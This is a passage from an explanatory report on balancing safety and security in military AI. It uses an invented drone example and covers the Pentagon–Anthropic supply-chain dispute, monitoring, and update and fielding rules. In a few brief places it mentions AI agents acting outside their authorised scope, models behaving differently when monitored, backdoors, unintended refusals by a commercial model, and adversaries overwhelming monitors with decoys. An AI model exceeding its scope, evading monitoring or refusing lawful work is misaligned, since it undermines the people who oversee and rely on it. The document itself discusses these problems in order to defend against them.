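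The harms may also differ in how easy they are to notice and undo. A crashed ground station is obvious, and the unit can go back to the old software, whereas an intruder may stay hidden for months. A full retest doesn't catch every fault either, so the zero in the table understates the risk of waiting. Programmes often reduce the danger by patching a few machines first. With ten ground stations, the army could patch one and watch it for a day, although an enemy could attack the other nine in the meantime.

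### Isolated networks and access for repairs

Security specialists prefer to cut sensitive networks off from the internet, because an attacker then needs an insider, a supplier or a USB stick to get in. Some attacks still succeed. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably entered the plant on a USB stick. Safety engineers object that isolation also keeps error reports from reaching developers and repairs from reaching users.

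The Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, shows both effects. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department or one of its main contractors, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. The deployed model doesn't change on its own and can be updated only by replacing it entirely with a new version. Cloud providers and the department test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. This arrangement protects against tampering by the supplier, but Anthropic will learn of a recurring mistake only if a user reports it.

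Programmes commonly compromise by using one-way links that let monitoring data out and nothing in, or by scheduling deliveries of updates that staff have scanned. Waiting for a scheduled delivery adds less risk on an isolated network than on an open one, because attacks are less likely. If deliveries come every 30 days, a repair waits 15 days on average. At a 0.2 per cent daily chance of attack, that wait adds a risk of about 3 per cent. If isolation cuts the daily chance to a tenth of that, the wait adds about 0.3 per cent. The compromise works less well for errors in the model's behaviour, such as failing to recognise a launcher, because isolation does not make those errors less likely.

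### Secrecy and independent testing

A good test report on the drone would list the conditions in which it misses launchers. That list would be very useful to an enemy, which is a sound reason to limit who sees the report. But the few cleared insiders who can read it may share the developers' assumptions, and some will have helped choose the design.

Security vetting of outside testers can be slow. According to the California court's order, the Pentagon's security agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic before clearing it to support top-secret projects. If a specialist testing firm faced a similar wait, it would miss most of a two-year programme unless vetting started before the contract for the system existed. Programmes can therefore keep a few cleared firms on call, although a small pool of firms that depend on defence work may become less independent over the years.

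Another compromise is for an outside laboratory to write the tests and for cleared staff to run them and send back only the scores. The laboratory can record a digital fingerprint of the test files and pass marks beforehand, so that nobody can drop the hard cases without being detected. However, the laboratory never sees the individual failures, and it might understand a strange pattern in them better than the staff would. A programme could also publish an unclassified model, built in the same way from public photographs, for anyone to attack. Outsiders might find a flaw in the method, but their results would not give the error rate of the secret model.

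### Detailed logs and the risk of leaks

If the drone's labels lead to a strike on a bus, investigators will want the video, the label, the model version, how long the analyst took and what she reported. Without these they can't tell whether the model, the analyst or an intruder was at fault. But an enemy who stole a complete log could learn where the drones fly, what they overlook and how fast the battalion reacts, so adding detail that helps investigators also increases the damage a theft would do.

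Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, has a limited form of logging. The order describes a safeguard that records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores. The government therefore keeps the sensitive record. It also has to provide people to review the scores, because the safeguard can't block anything itself.

A common compromise is to keep less detail for longer. The army might store full video for 30 days on a separate encrypted system, then keep only the labels, the analyst's decisions and a random one in 20 of the video clips. It would keep everything from any flight that preceded a strike, so investigators would still have the footage if a village reported a wrongful strike three months later. Footage of a missed launcher would probably be gone if nobody connected the error with the drone within 30 days. The length of this period should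 therefore depend on how quickly errors come to light.

### Locking a system after a suspected intrusion

Security staff who see signs of an intruder usually want to lock the system, because waiting gives the intruder more time to steal or alter something. But a commander in battle may prefer a drone that an enemy might have tampered with to no drone at all.

False alarms complicate the choice. Suppose that intruders get into the ground station on one day in 1,000, and that an alarm goes off on 90 per cent of those days and on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real. If every alarm locked the system for two days, false alarms would leave the battalion without the drone's labels for about a week each year. An enemy who knew the rule could also trigger alarms before an attack.

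During an offensive, however, the enemy may try much harder to break in. If intruders succeed on one day in 50, about 65 per cent of the same alarm's warnings are correct. The alarm becomes more believable just when the battalion most needs the drone, so both a rule that suits peacetime and a rule of always carrying on despite the alarm may be wrong in combat.

Locking only part of the system makes the choice less stark. The battalion could turn off the model's labels and have the analyst watch the plain video, which is slower but avoids the danger that she won't look because of a false "civilian" label. It could also load an earlier copy of the model from protected storage, or disconnect one ground station and keep the others. Each fallback needs to be tested in advance, because a state that is safe on paper may be dangerous in use, as the US Navy found with its drifting boats. The orders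 should also say who may lock the system, for how long, and who may overrule that person.

### Sharing scarce experts

A programme may have only one engineer who understands the drone's model well. Suppose the safety team wants her for a trial in snow, and the red team wants her help testing whether paint can disguise launchers from the model. There is a case for putting the safety trial first if the battalion will certainly operate in snow and may never face an enemy that paints its launchers this way. But fixing the problems the red team finds may take months of retraining, so starting its tests late could delay the whole programme.

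Combining the work often saves more time than arguing over priorities. Suppose the snow trial needs 15 of her days and the red-team exercise needs 10, and each includes six days of preparing vehicles, cameras and scoring. A joint trial would need that preparation only once, so it would take 19 days instead of 25. The testers would have to film painted and unpainted launchers, each with and without snow, to tell whether paint or snow caused a miss. Someone else should also judge the results, because the model is her own.

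A security incident can disrupt any plan because everyone who knows the system joins the response and the safety work stops. Managers can guard against this by reserving part of each specialist's time for safety and part for security, and by recording when an emergency uses up the reserved time. Where staff cuts have left almost no specialists, a delay may be the only honest option.

### What control may a supplier keep?

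A supplier can limit the use of its model by contract, by training it to refuse certain requests, or by keeping the technical means to change it or switch it off. There is a safety argument for all three, because the supplier usually knows best where the model fails and may discover a dangerous fault after delivery. If the drone's contractor found in June that its model had learned the false rule about roof markings, a remote switch would let it stop all 200 drones within minutes.

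An intruder in the contractor's offices could use the same switch at the start of an enemy attack. The contractor might also use it in a payment dispute, or because its directors objected to a war. Commanders would have to plan for that possibility even if the contractor never used the switch.

In NSPM-11, the White House orders national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's promise never to use a remote shutdown switch would therefore not be enough. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always turn them off, so a strict reading would push agencies towards running models on computers they control.

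In the memorandum, the phrase about approval comes after the words on modification and may apply only to them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies prior approval to disabling and degrading as well. The drone's contractor could keep a switch that works only when an official also agrees if the fact sheet's reading is correct, but no switch at all if the phrase covers only modification.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against these policies. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year when national security requires it. They must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, and cannot delegate the report. Breaking Defense connected the waiver with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities that the NSA was already using.

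A duty to warn would preserve much of the safety benefit. The drone's contractor would have to report a dangerous fault within, say, 24 hours. Only the army could stop the drones, and it would keep an older model to fall back on. An official under pressure might ignore the warning, so it should go to the safety authority as well as the programme manager. This arrangement deals with faults, but it doesn't help a supplier that objects to a use its customer considers lawful, as in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

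### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, CDAO signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar language into all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, which implied that Claude was a danger. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude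 without restrictions, which implied that the department needed it.

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

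Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during operations, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company wanted a role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either exclusion. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

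Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes a more general argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty that a force can't plan around. This seems to me the stronger part of the Pentagon's case, because a unit under fire can't rely on an exception that requires a phone call.

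Anthropic replied that it was not seeking a veto over particular operations. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also pointed out that its exclusions existed only in the contract, because it had no technical means of enforcing them.

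### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 8 April the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, because it did not want judges to manage the supply of vital AI during an active conflict.

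In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin, of the California court, found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was one. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

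On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may interfere with a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. It held that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic never touched the model again, and that the designation resulted from a refused contract term rather than the company's advocacy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates.

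Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency and accepted the Pentagon's fear that a refusal in combat could get people killed. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent. According to the California record of what appears to be the same incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Because the incident involved the commercial version, it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it does show that training can produce unintended refusals.

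Testers could examine much of this. If they gave Claude Gov 299 independent, realistic tasks and it refused none, they would have support for a refusal rate below 1 per cent on tasks of that kind. Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why testing before deployment would not be enough to find hidden biases. One possible reason is that a backdoor can escape ordinary tests, but this applies to every supplier's model. Testing could also show whether Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but not who should decide which lawful uses to allow. In his half of the article with Horowitz, Nguyen similarly argues that NSPM-11's supplier clause settles who controls a deployed system but not who sets the limits on its use. He would have Congress set those limits.

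On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to reach any government contractor, according to a Reuters account in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul (*Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

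Until then the second designation stands, and the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk (reproduced in Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He said the department was not using Claude for war or supply chain work. Excluding Claude also creates safety work. The department has to test whatever replaces it in each job, and the replacement may fail in ways that users have not yet learned to expect.

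### Recording a decision about combined risk

Conflicts between safety and security are easier to settle if a programme has agreed beforehand how to decide them. A workable procedure has four parts:

1. One named person owns the combined risk. Safety and security staff both advise, using the same period and the same scale of harm.
2. The owner writes down the choice, the alternatives and the reason.
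3. The decision expires on a stated date.
4. Stated events trigger a review before that date.

The owner needs authority over both security and safety risks. In the United States, different officials accept these risks, so the owner will often be the most junior officer who can direct all of those officials. That officer can't sign in place of an official whom law or policy makes responsible, but can require the officials to compare the options together. In Britain, responsibility can be similarly split between a project's senior owner and the duty holder for risks to life.

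For the drone's patch, the record could be as short as this invented one:

| Entry | Decision |
|---|---|
| Owner | The brigadier responsible for the drone programme |
| Choice | Test the patch for three days, then install it and continue the full retest |
| Reason | Estimated risk of 1.1%, against 2.0% for patching now and 3.9% for waiting |
| Main doubt | The 0.2% daily chance of attack is a guess |
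| Time limit | 20 days, when the full retest is due |
| Triggers for review | An attack on the same flaw elsewhere; late labels after installation; a move to a more dangerous area |

A single owner can also make a large mistake, especially if their career depends on fielding the system quickly. Either specialist should therefore be able to send a disagreement to a more senior officer, with both estimates attached. In combat there may be no time for that, so the owner can delegate a limited choice in advance. The officer at the ground station might be allowed to turn off the drone's labels for an hour and record the reason afterwards.

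NSPM-11's waivers include a responsible official, a written report and a one-year limit. Nothing in the memorandum reopens a waiver sooner, even if the supplier replaces the model. Time limits have little effect if officials renew exceptions automatically. A renewal should require new evidence and approval from a more senior official. If the owner requests a third renewal on the same grounds, the requirement should probably be changed or the system redesigned.

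## Monitoring and updating fielded systems

An expiry date on an accepted risk makes the programme review it, but a fielded system can go wrong in its first week. The roads, the enemy, the users and the software all change, so somebody has to keep checking that the evidence behind the approval still applies to the system in use.

US Department of Defense policy requires monitoring of fielded AI systems. An authorising official can accept the risk of going without it, but must record the reasons and obtain an exception to policy. Even so, respondents for three of the ten projects in GAO's survey did not know whether their project would monitor its system's outputs.

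Methods are still immature, according to NIST (2026). The agency held workshops on deployed AI with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Most of the discussion concerned civilian and generative AI, but several of the problems raised also apply to the invented drone.

### What to watch

| What to watch | Signal on the drone | Ordinary causes | Signs of an attack |
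|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Pictures get darker, or show objects that the training photographs lack | A new season or region; a dirty lens | The change affects one kind of vehicle only |
| Accuracy | The model misses more launchers that the army has placed as a check | Drift; a bad update | The missed launchers share a marking, and unmarked ones beside them come out right |
| User overrides | The analyst rejects many more labels, or almost none | Worse labels; a new analyst; fatigue; too little time | A burst of false labels just before an enemy move |
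| Tampering | The model's digital fingerprint does not match the approved one | Unrecorded maintenance; failing memory | Nobody can trace the change to an authorised person |
| Use outside approved conditions | Logs show flights after dark, or labels arriving every 20 seconds | Urgent missions; unclear orders | Someone has altered the clock or position data |

When an analyst overrides fewer of a model's labels, the model may have improved, or the analyst may have stopped checking. The time she spends on each label helps distinguish the two. If it drops from 40 seconds to 10 as her overrides fall, she is probably approving labels without checking them properly.

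General-purpose models also need checks on what material they show each user. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an AI tool connected to a system may summarise material that its user has no permission to read. Accuracy checks and login alerts would not reveal this problem, because the summary could be accurate and the user could be acting in good faith.

### Telling an attack from drift

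Drift is a change in the data that a model receives after training. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA and its partners, offers the rule of thumb that gradual changes suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attack. This is a sensible starting point because seasons change over weeks and many attackers want quick results.

The rule can fail in both directions. Drift can be sudden, as when snow covers a road overnight or, in one of the guidance's own examples, a data feed switches from miles to kilometres. An enemy who knows the rule could make an attack look like drift by painting two launchers a week, so that misses climb slowly over ten weeks.

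A replay test is more informative. The ground crew keeps 500 stored pictures with the labels the approved model gave them, and runs them through the fielded model again when something looks wrong. If the labels differ, the model or its computer has changed. If they match, the cause probably lies in the scenes, the camera or the enemy's paint. A match does not rule out a backdoor planted before approval, because the approved version would have had it too. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so testers would have to repeat each request and compare failure rates.

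The crew can look at which vehicles the model gets wrong. If misses double after the first snow across lorries, jeeps and launchers, snow is the likely cause. If the additional misses are all launchers with a striped roof, the unit should assume an attack until someone finds another explanation.

An attacker may also target the monitoring itself. The Department of Defense warns of adversaries who flood a system with "chaff data" to influence its outputs, or who send inputs meant to make monitoring more expensive. Against the drone, an enemy could park 50 cheap decoys along the road. At 40 seconds each, the analyst would spend over half an hour reviewing them, and a real launcher could be waiting in the same queue.

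In 2026, AI agents from several companies acted outside their authorised scope, so a fault can start inside the protected network without an intruder. Programmes that use agents should record each agent's actions as well as who logs in, and keep the log where the agent cannot edit it. NIST reports concern that some models behave differently when they detect monitoring, which would make a clean log weaker evidence that an agent stayed within its scope.

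### Measuring accuracy when nobody knows the right answer

Counting errors requires someone to know what was really on the road. NIST lists this as a general barrier, since correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. The analyst rechecks only one in 20 of the drone's civilian labels, which is too few to catch a slow decline in accuracy. Even if the miss rate rose from 2 to 10 per cent, she would find a missed launcher only about every ten months.

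The army could instead drive its own launchers, or good dummies, under the drone 40 times a month without telling the analyst. Staff then choose how many misses should raise an alarm. If the passes are independent, the results are:

| Alarm after | False alarms while the miss rate is 2% | Chance of an alarm in the first month at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses | About one every 22 months | 78% |
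| 4 or more misses | About one every ten years | 58% |

Three looks like the better choice, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a missed decline could lead to the loss of a column. The check would catch a dirty lens, but it could miss a decline caused by a vehicle new to the model, because the army's launchers may not look like the enemy's newest ones.

The programme should set such thresholds before fielding, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away poor results. The Department of Defense similarly wants programmes to define the conditions for retraining before operations begin.

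### Why safety and security staff need the same records

Suppose a drone's misses rise on a Tuesday. Safety staff, who see only the labels and weather records, find light fog and order more photographs of fog. Security staff, who see only the network logs, find that a maintenance laptop connected to the ground station on Monday night, but they close the alert because the password was valid. Anyone who saw both sets of records would ask what the laptop had changed.

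A shared record needs the model's fingerprint, a sample of the pictures, the labels, the analyst's decisions and the network events, all timestamped from the same clock. If the clocks differ by an hour, investigators may wrongly conclude that the laptop connected after the first miss and rule it out as the cause. Participants in the NIST workshops described logs scattered across different parts of a system. They also asked how to monitor a system cut off from outside networks, but did not settle the question. The one-way link described earlier, which carries data out of the isolated network, is one answer.

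Teams can share a record without giving everyone access to all of it. A safety engineer may need to know that a laptop connected, but not how the security team identified it. The earlier limits on keeping full video also apply to the joint record.

### The update procedure

Monitoring often ends in an update, which can void the evidence that the programme started with. A careful programme works through six steps:

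1. **Identify the change.** The contractor lists every altered file, data set, setting and supplier. A new use counts as a change even if the software stays the same.
2. **Decide which evidence it voids.** The programme goes through the assurance case claim by claim.
3. **Run regression tests.** Testers run the old and new versions on the same material.
4. **Renew approvals.** The authorising official, the safety authority and the commander each look at the part of the risk that has changed.
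5. **Release in stages.** A few units use the new version first.
6. **Keep a way back.** Every unit can return to the previous version.

The second step takes the most judgement. For the drone, the answers might look like this:

| Change | Evidence it voids | Evidence that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| New map display at the ground station | Display tests; the analyst's checking speed | Trials of the model; red-team results on paint |
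| New camera | Trials of the model; hardware tests | Origin of the training photographs |
| Model retrained on snow photographs | Trials of the model; red-team results; the analyst's rejection rate | Airframe and encryption tests |
| Move to forest, with no new software | Trials of the model; part of the hazard analysis | Security of the ground station |

Regression tests can mislead if testers compare only the total number of errors. Suppose the old and new models each miss 60 of 3,000 stored images of launchers. If only 20 of the missed images are the same, the new model misses 40 launchers that the old one found. Testers should examine those 40 images, because they may all show one type of launcher. Testers also need to replace some of the stored images regularly, because after a year of updates the contractor will have learned which ones the model gets wrong and may have tuned the model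 to them.

Some approvals can be faster than others. Under a continuous authorisation, the security decision may already cover a routine update, although the Department of Defense wants vulnerability and code scans whenever a programme adds a new model. The safety authority must still agree that the old trials apply or that new ones have replaced them.

A staged release is better at limiting the damage from a bad update than at detecting it. Suppose an update introduces one dangerous error per 1,000 flying hours, and the army installs it on ten of its 200 drones for two weeks. If each drone flies about ten hours a week, the ten will fly 200 hours in total, with an 18 per cent chance of revealing the error. Installing the update on all 200 drones would produce about four errors in the same period. The small release therefore prevents most of the harm, but two weeks without an error are weak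 evidence that the update has no rare faults. Urgent patches may justify shorter stages.

Rolling back an update restores the old version's faults, including any security flaw that the update had fixed. The old version may not even run if the update changed the format of the ground station's files, so crews should practise rolling back before they need to.

### The retesting burden

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the drone's model misses fewer than one launcher in 1,000, testers need 2,995 independent trials without a miss. If the supplier updated the system every month and each update voided that result, testers would need 12 × 2,995 = 35,940 trials a year. At 100 trials a day, testing each version would take 30 days, so they would finish one version as the next arrived.

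Even that effort could still let a bad version through. If all twelve versions missed exactly one launcher in 1,000, each would have a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the chance of at least one passing would be 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²).

Comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, according to a Defense Department information centre's slides on the department's guidebook for testing AI-enabled systems (CSIAC, 2025). Testers are instead expected to go beyond the conditions they have tried and describe a system's capabilities, limits and risks more broadly. That is probably unavoidable, but a broad description is easier to overstate than a count of trials, so programmes should state their assumptions when they test less.

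**Modular assurance cases** tie each claim to the parts of the system that it depends on. Suppose only three of the twelve updates change the model, while the others change the map display or the radio. Testers then need three full trials, or 8,985 launchers in total. This assumes that the other nine updates do not change the model's input or speed. A camera driver that sharpens pictures would violate this assumption without changing the model file, which is a good reason to replay the stored pictures after every update. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes task-based certification, which could similarly divide the evidence, but by task instead of by component.

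Automated tests can run thousands of stored pictures overnight. The programme might then hold one full live trial a year and test the other two new models on 299 live launchers each, for a total of 3,593 launchers. This assumes that the stored pictures still resemble conditions on the road. The live evidence for those two models would also be weaker, because 299 successes support only a claim that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, ten times the original limit. Only the stored pictures would support the stricter claim for those models.

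**Run-time limits** reduce how reliable testing must show the AI to be. For the drone, they help with the steering software but not with the recogniser, because a monitor cannot check its labels. Suppose the drone may leave its permitted area on no more than one flight in 1,000, and a trusted monitor stops nine out of ten departures. The steering software by itself can then fail on one flight in 100 (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001). Testing it on 299 flights after every monthly update takes 3,588 flights a year, a tenth of the original number.

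That saving assumes that the monitor still stops nine in ten failures after the steering software changes. If the monitor catches only half of a new version's failures, the combined rate could be one in 200, five times the limit. Testers should therefore test the monitor against each new version's failures, preferably by provoking them in simulation.

### The September 2026 software instruction

AI tools now write some of the updates to fielded systems. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, sets the Defense Department's rules for this practice. It covers software in programmes of any size, but excludes research and prototype software until it enters acquisition or operational use.

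Developers remain accountable for code that an AI tool generates or modifies, and must treat it as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. AI-generated code and automated tests also go through the same or similar review as hand-written ones. Reviewing the tests is sensible because an AI tool could get a requirement wrong in both the code and the test, so the faulty code would pass.

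Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a Pentagon playbook, argues for the review by citing research in which organisations that adopted AI code generation quickly, without matching oversight, had more duplicated code and declining quality. Those organisations may have differed in other ways too, so the research does not prove that better review would have prevented the decline.

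AI tools do not shorten the time needed to review the changes they propose. If a tool proposes 40 safety-critical changes a week to the drone's ground station, and a qualified engineer needs two hours to review each, the programme needs two full-time reviewers. A single reviewer would have to rush the work or leave half the changes unreviewed. The rule on human approval sets no minimum review time and does not require a reviewer from outside the development team. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads the text as suggesting that personnel could be held responsible if things go wrong, which may encourage reviewers to take longer.

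Programmes must also keep a record of the models, versions and significant data sets "used to generate or test software". This record resembles a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. If researchers found that an AI coding tool tended to introduce a particular flaw, the drone programme could look up which updates it had written with that tool.

The wording fits the coding assistant better than the fielded model, so a contractor could list the assistant that wrote the map display and leave out the recogniser and its photographs. The stated purpose of tracing "AI-driven components" supports a wider reading, but a programme manager would do better to name the recogniser in the contract. The rule on human review has a similar gap, because nobody can review a retrained recogniser line by line. Its approval has to depend on tests and on the origin of its data.

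Another part of DoW's instruction covers fielded AI more directly. It requires programmes to set measurable benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. Programmes must also be able to return to an earlier version, and must hold periodic independent cyber tests even if automated tests run continuously. If these rules had applied in 2025, the projects that answered "don't know" when GAO asked about monitoring would have been able to answer.

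The preferred purchasing route is the Software Acquisition Pathway, which the department designed for frequent software releases. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) questions whether existing routes can keep up with systems that depend on changing data and models. The concern is fair, because the drone's performance can fall even when its developers haven't released an update.

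### Reporting incidents

A participant in the NIST workshops asked where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and found the answer still unclear. Operators at a ground station usually cannot tell the two apart, so they should have one place to report both, and each report should reach safety and security staff at the same time.

For the drone, the unit should first make the situation safe, for instance by turning off the labels. It should then copy the model, logs and video before anyone restarts or reinstalls the software, because a restart can destroy traces of an intruder. The report should give the time, the model's fingerprint, what the model did, what people did in response and any harm. Other units with the same model need a warning the same day, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

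A unit can count expected errors automatically and report individually only those that cause harm, form a pattern or exceed a threshold. If it had to report every error, the important ones would be hard to find. For example, if 200 drones each mislabelled ten objects as launchers every month, the army would receive 2,000 reports a month. The unit should also report near misses, such as a strike that an officer cancelled at the last moment, because they reveal the same faults as accidents but do much less harm.

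In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a central Defense Department programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that incidents would include events in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse. That definition would cover both attacks and ordinary drift, so people could report an event before knowing its cause.

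The draft protects people who report in good faith, including contractors. But it promises only that they will not face adverse contract action because of the report "alone", and Wiley doubts that this gives contractors as much security as they would hope for. A contractor who reported the doctored photographs might reasonably fear that the department would find another reason to end the contract. Wiley also suggests that broad reporting could make companies hesitate to share unfinished models, which would hinder early testing.

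### Withdrawing a system

The Cipher Brief's contributor calls for clear thresholds for pausing, updating, restricting or removing an AI tool. In the drone's case, these might be:

- **Restrict** its use when one condition, such as dusk, causes the trouble.
- **Pause** the labels when the fingerprint does not match, when monitoring has stopped working or when staff can't establish which version is running.
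- **Return** to the previous model when the new one crosses its error limit and the old one still meets its own.
- **Remove** the model when it stays above the limit and no available version or restriction brings it back, or when nobody can repair it any longer.

Withdrawing a model from use should not depend on proof of an attack. If a drone's model misses 30 of every 100 launchers, the column relying on it is in the same danger whether the cause is snow or sabotage. But the commander does need to compare the model with whatever would replace it. Having an analyst watch the drone's video without labels may be safer than using a bad model, but sending soldiers ahead on foot may not be.

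Someone other than the programme manager should be able to pause use of the system, and returning it to service should require evidence that the cause of the problem is gone. Two weeks without reported problems is weak evidence if the drones did not fly or the enemy stopped moving launchers during that time.

A withdrawn model still needs protection, because an enemy could use it to prepare camouflage against its successor. The Department of Defense wants disposal to cover the model's parameters, data, test results and associated software, as well as the machines that held them. For cloud storage, staff destroy the encryption keys, which leaves the data unreadable. If a failure is unexplained, investigators should take a protected copy of this material before disposal, because a later incident may show what caused the earlier one.

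## Deciding when to field a system, and the effect on the pace of adoption

Before fielding a system, officials have to compare it with what would be used instead, just as a commander does when withdrawing a faulty model. For example, a battalion that doesn't get a drone to warn it of danger still has to drive down the road, either with scouts ahead or without warning. Officials also have options besides approval and refusal, and evidence that is too weak for one decision may be enough for another.

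### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | Evidence it needs | For the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Many units will rely on the system throughout its stated use | A complete assurance case, an authority to operate, trials that match the size of the fleet, and working monitoring | All 200 drones fly over the stated roads |
| Limited or time-limited approval | The evidence covers only part of the intended use, or somebody is still closing a gap | Evidence of the same quality for the narrower use, limits that the unit can keep, and an end date | Ten drones fly in open country for three months |
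| Trial use | The main unknown is how the system performs with ordinary troops | A hazard analysis, protection against the worst failures, and a way to record the right answers | The drone flies, but scouts go ahead as well and nobody acts on a label alone |
| Refusal | The alternative is better, or nobody can limit the harm | A comparison with what the unit would otherwise do, and a list of what would change the decision | The battalion keeps its scouts |

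A limited approval reduces risk mainly by limiting how much the system is used. Suppose the drones have flown 3,000 hours in trials without a dangerous error, which is evidence that the error rate is below one per 1,000 hours. At ten hours a week each, 200 drones would fly 26,000 hours in three months and could make up to 26 dangerous errors on average. Ten drones would fly 1,300 hours and make no more than one or two on average.

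If those 1,300 hours also pass without a dangerous error, the total rises to 4,300 hours and the error rate the evidence supports falls to about 0.7 per 1,000 hours. This works only if somebody checks for missed launchers, because three months without complaints would add very little evidence.

Once the battalion depends on the drone, officials may find refusing to renew a time-limited approval harder than refusing approval at the start, because they would be taking the drone away. They should therefore write down the conditions for renewal before the first flight.

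A decision not to field a system also needs evidence. Suppose scouts find 70 of every 100 launchers in time, and a drone and its analyst find 60. The army should refuse to replace the scouts with the drone. But if the two miss launchers independently, together they would find 88 (1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88), so the same figures support using the drone alongside the scouts.

### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on equipment that detects or brings down hostile drones. The memo deals with four reviews that many military systems have to pass, though it isn't specifically about AI and would not cover the invented surveillance drone. The table combines accounts from ExecutiveGov and *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

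| Review | What it is for | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Deciding whether a system may run on defence networks | One process for the whole department within 30 days, to cut approval of tested systems from months to days or weeks |
| Spectrum | Keeping radio signals from interfering with one another | A review within 30 days of how units ask for frequencies |
| Weapons safety | Protecting the system's own users and bystanders | No repeat review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk |
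| Legal | Checking that a weapon is lawful | A decision within about ten days of receiving the necessary information; no extensive review of equipment that is not a weapon |

Every obstacle to approval must have an owner, a deadline and a route for appeal. Separate owners and deadlines make it easier for programmes to run the four reviews in parallel, though Hegseth does not appear to require this. Where tests suggest low or manageable risk, approvers must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. They must also use evidence that another service or agency has already accepted.

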